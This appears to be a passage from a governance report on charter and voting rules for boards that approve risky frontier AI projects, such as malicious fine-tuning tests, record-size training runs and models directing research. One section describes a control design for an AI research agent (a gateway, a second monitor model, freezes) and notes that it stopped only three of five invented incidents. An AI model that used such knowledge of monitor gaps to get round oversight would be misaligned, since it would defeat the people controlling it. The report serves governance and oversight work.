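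**Training an isolated copy.** OpenAI did something like this to gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", which means training copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. The copies still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level. They might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology.

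These results helped OpenAI decide to release the model. Tests of the ordinary version would have been much weaker evidence, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that the larger model had not reached the High threshold. The charter would also require a vote before anyone made the dangerous copy.

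Suppose six board members support such a test and three object that the copy might get out. The proposal fails in Tier 3. Someone outside the team then tries and fails to reach the internet from inside the test environment, so the classifier moves the proposal to Tier 2, where the same six votes are enough. Only the classifier may move a proposal, and only on new evidence. Otherwise, teams would learn to relabel proposals the board had rejected. If the copy's browser used the live web, the proposal would stay in Tier 3. Using stored web pages would avoid that, but the test might then understate what a real attacker could do.

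**A run ten times the record.** The team asks for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a tenfold jump is about 17 months of growth in one step. Forethought's plan for an international project would make such jumps on purpose. It would fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to build a long lead that leaves time to slow down later. But the bigger the jump, the less the board can infer about the new model from the last one.

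The list of papers is partly based on the MIRI treaty, whose technical body also approves in advance a set of small changes engineers may make during the run. Advance approval is worth copying, because otherwise the board would have to vote on every adjustment or let the team change whatever it liked.

The safety case is complete only when an outside review is attached. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One reason was the report's reliance on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. A nine-member board that read only the report could easily have accepted the survey.

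Suppose the vote is again six to three. The run does not start, and the opponents say they distrust the forecast of the model's capabilities. A run three times the record would test that forecast. It would also need seven votes, but the opponents would have a reason to support it.

**Letting a model direct research.** Organisations can drift into this work. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that its models write more than 80% of the code it merges and lead 26% of its AI research and development.

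Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a threshold by results. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold.

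Whether Anthropic has reached that point is disputed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

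In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an earlier warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low.

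A board that had to settle this argument before classifying a project might never classify it. Under the charter, the board therefore classifies a project by whether a person approved each experiment and each change to the successor's training or tests, which it can check in the logs. People may approve these without reading them, so the internal auditors should sample the approvals.

Ginns and colleagues suggest controls that the board could require. The model works in an isolated environment, and each of its actions passes through a gateway, ordinary software that records the action and can stop it. A second monitoring model, from a different developer, must approve any action that is not routine. Any monitor can freeze the work, but only a person from an outside panel can lift a freeze. Here, the safety body could serve as that panel. When they tested the design on five invented incidents,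 it stopped three before they took effect, so the board should not treat it as complete protection.

The 90-day expiry follows from the same arithmetic as the threshold. Effective compute triples in six months at the ordinary ninefold rate and in three months at the doubled rate.

A company's directors may have a legal reason to keep this decision for themselves. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that boards of companies that use self-improving AI already risk liability under Delaware's duty of oversight. The directors would also need the full evidence, because the public assessment leaves out most of what METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted to avoid helping other developers.

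### Two absent members

If two members miss a Tier 3 vote, all seven members present must agree, because the charter still requires seven votes. Under a rule of two-thirds of those voting, five votes would be enough. The table uses the same accuracy and scoring as before.

| Rule | Members voting | Votes needed | Sound projects approved | Dangerous projects approved | Points over 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
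| Seven of all nine | 9 | 7 | 74% | 0.03% | 63 |
| Seven of all nine | 7 | 7 | 21% | 0.001% | 19 |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 9 | 6 | 91% | 0.31% | 52 |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 7 | 5 | 85% | 0.47% | 30 |

Basing the threshold on all members keeps dangerous projects out, but with two members absent, approval must be unanimous, so every member present has a veto. Basing it only on those voting lets through about 15 times as many dangerous projects as a full board would under the charter. With seven voters, the best threshold is six votes, which scores 48 points. Naming two substitutes in advance is better. If they judge as well as the absent members, the board keeps its 63 points, and nobody can block a project by staying away.

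### Two more veto holders

During negotiations, two outside bodies might each demand a veto over Tier 3 projects. If each wrongly blocks one sound project in ten and their errors are independent, the chance that a sound project passes falls from 74% to about 60% (0.74 × 0.9 × 0.9). Even if each body also stops 80% of dangerous projects, the score drops from 63 points to 54, because a seven-vote rule already stops nearly all of them.

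If the founders have to accept both vetoes, they should lower the threshold to six votes. Sound projects then pass 74% of the time again, and the board approves about 0.01% of dangerous ones, fewer than under the original charter. This works only if both bodies with a veto do their own tests. If those bodies only read the board's papers, the founders should keep the seven-vote rule.

### Splitting the run, or waiting

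A team that expects to lose the vote on its tenfold run could ask for ten runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, each continuing from the model the last one produced. None of these runs exceeds the record, so each would need only five votes if the charter judged runs one at a time. The charter prevents this by counting computation over a model's whole life. The second run would bring the total to 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the record, so it would need seven votes.

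The team might argue that the later runs are only adjustments, but in the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues define a training run to include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over settings that update a model. A cleverer team could train ten separate models and use their outputs to train an eleventh, so applicants should have to list on the application form any models whose outputs they use for training.

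Researchers can get around the voting rules by waiting as well as by splitting a run. If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold a year, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP next year could match the tenfold run proposed today, and would need only five votes. The draft charter does not prevent this. To do so, the record, like any fixed limit on computation, has to be lowered each year. At the tenfold rate, the record would fall to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a year, and the director's limit to 5 × 10²⁴.

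### A veto for unrelated reasons

Seven members approve the tenfold run, but the country that hosts half of the project's chips refuses to allow the new model's weights on its territory, saying it fears theft. Its officials have also been asking for a larger share of the project's income.

The veto is valid under the charter because the host has given a written reason about the project, but it applies only in that country. The project can train the model on the other half of its chips, though the run will take about 180 days instead of 90. A narrow veto becomes more powerful as the chips become more concentrated, and a country that hosted nearly all of them could stop any large run.

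If the safety body examines the evidence of a planned theft and does not support the objection, the other members will at least know what kind of dispute it is. They could then let the veto lapse after 30 days, though some states might refuse to host anything as a result. Setting the host's payment before any vote would probably help more, because it would leave less to bargain over.

### Signs that a charter is failing

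The people using a charter can work around it even when its text looks sound. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of misconduct.

| Sign | Records that would reveal it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The board never refuses a proposal | Every request and vote, including withdrawn requests | Teams drop weak proposals early |
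| Most projects sit just below a limit | Computation requested and computation used, for every project | Budgets or hardware happen to come in that size |
| Officials keep renewing emergency powers | The start, end and reason for each emergency order | The emergency is real and long |
| The board votes after work has begun | Times of votes beside the data centre's job logs | The early work needed no approval |
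| Limits rise soon after projects reach them | Dated versions of the charter with changes marked | New evidence shows that the old limit was too strict |
| More and more work moves to Tier 1 | Each project's first tier, later tiers and the reasons for each move | The board has passed familiar cases down |
| Concessions follow vetoes | Written reasons for vetoes beside later agreements with the holder | The agreements were already under way |

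Under the assumptions behind the charter, a Tier 3 board would refuse about a third of its proposals, counting both sound and dangerous ones, and would approve ten in a row less than 2% of the time. A real board's refusal rate will differ, but a board that has approved 30 large runs without refusing any should find out why.

The director's emergency powers should cover only stopping work. A charter for an AI institute at Clarkson University goes further, letting the executive director take provisional action when delay would materially harm, among other things, the institute's reputation or funding prospects, and report it at the board's next meeting. That wording may suit a university institute, but in a laboratory that trains frontier models it could let a director start a training run to please an investor.

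Timing is easy to check if the rules clearly require prior approval. The *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2026) of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, requires prior board approval by resolution for commitments outside a board-approved plan. To enforce a similar rule, an auditor needs job logs that the project team cannot edit.

Changes to limits are harder to interpret. Anthropic publishes each version of its safety policy with the changes marked, and five versions took effect between February and July 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Frequent revision may be sensible in a field that moves this fast, but it would be worrying if limits loosened whenever a project was about to reach them. Outsiders can use the dated versions to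 look for that pattern.

Someone outside the project has to read these records. Anthropic plans to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. That review will not assess the substance of its decisions, so a board could pass a similar review while approving poor safety cases, as long as it did so on time and with the required number of votes. The board's reviewer should also reopen a sample of approved cases and compare the predictions in each with what the model could actually do.
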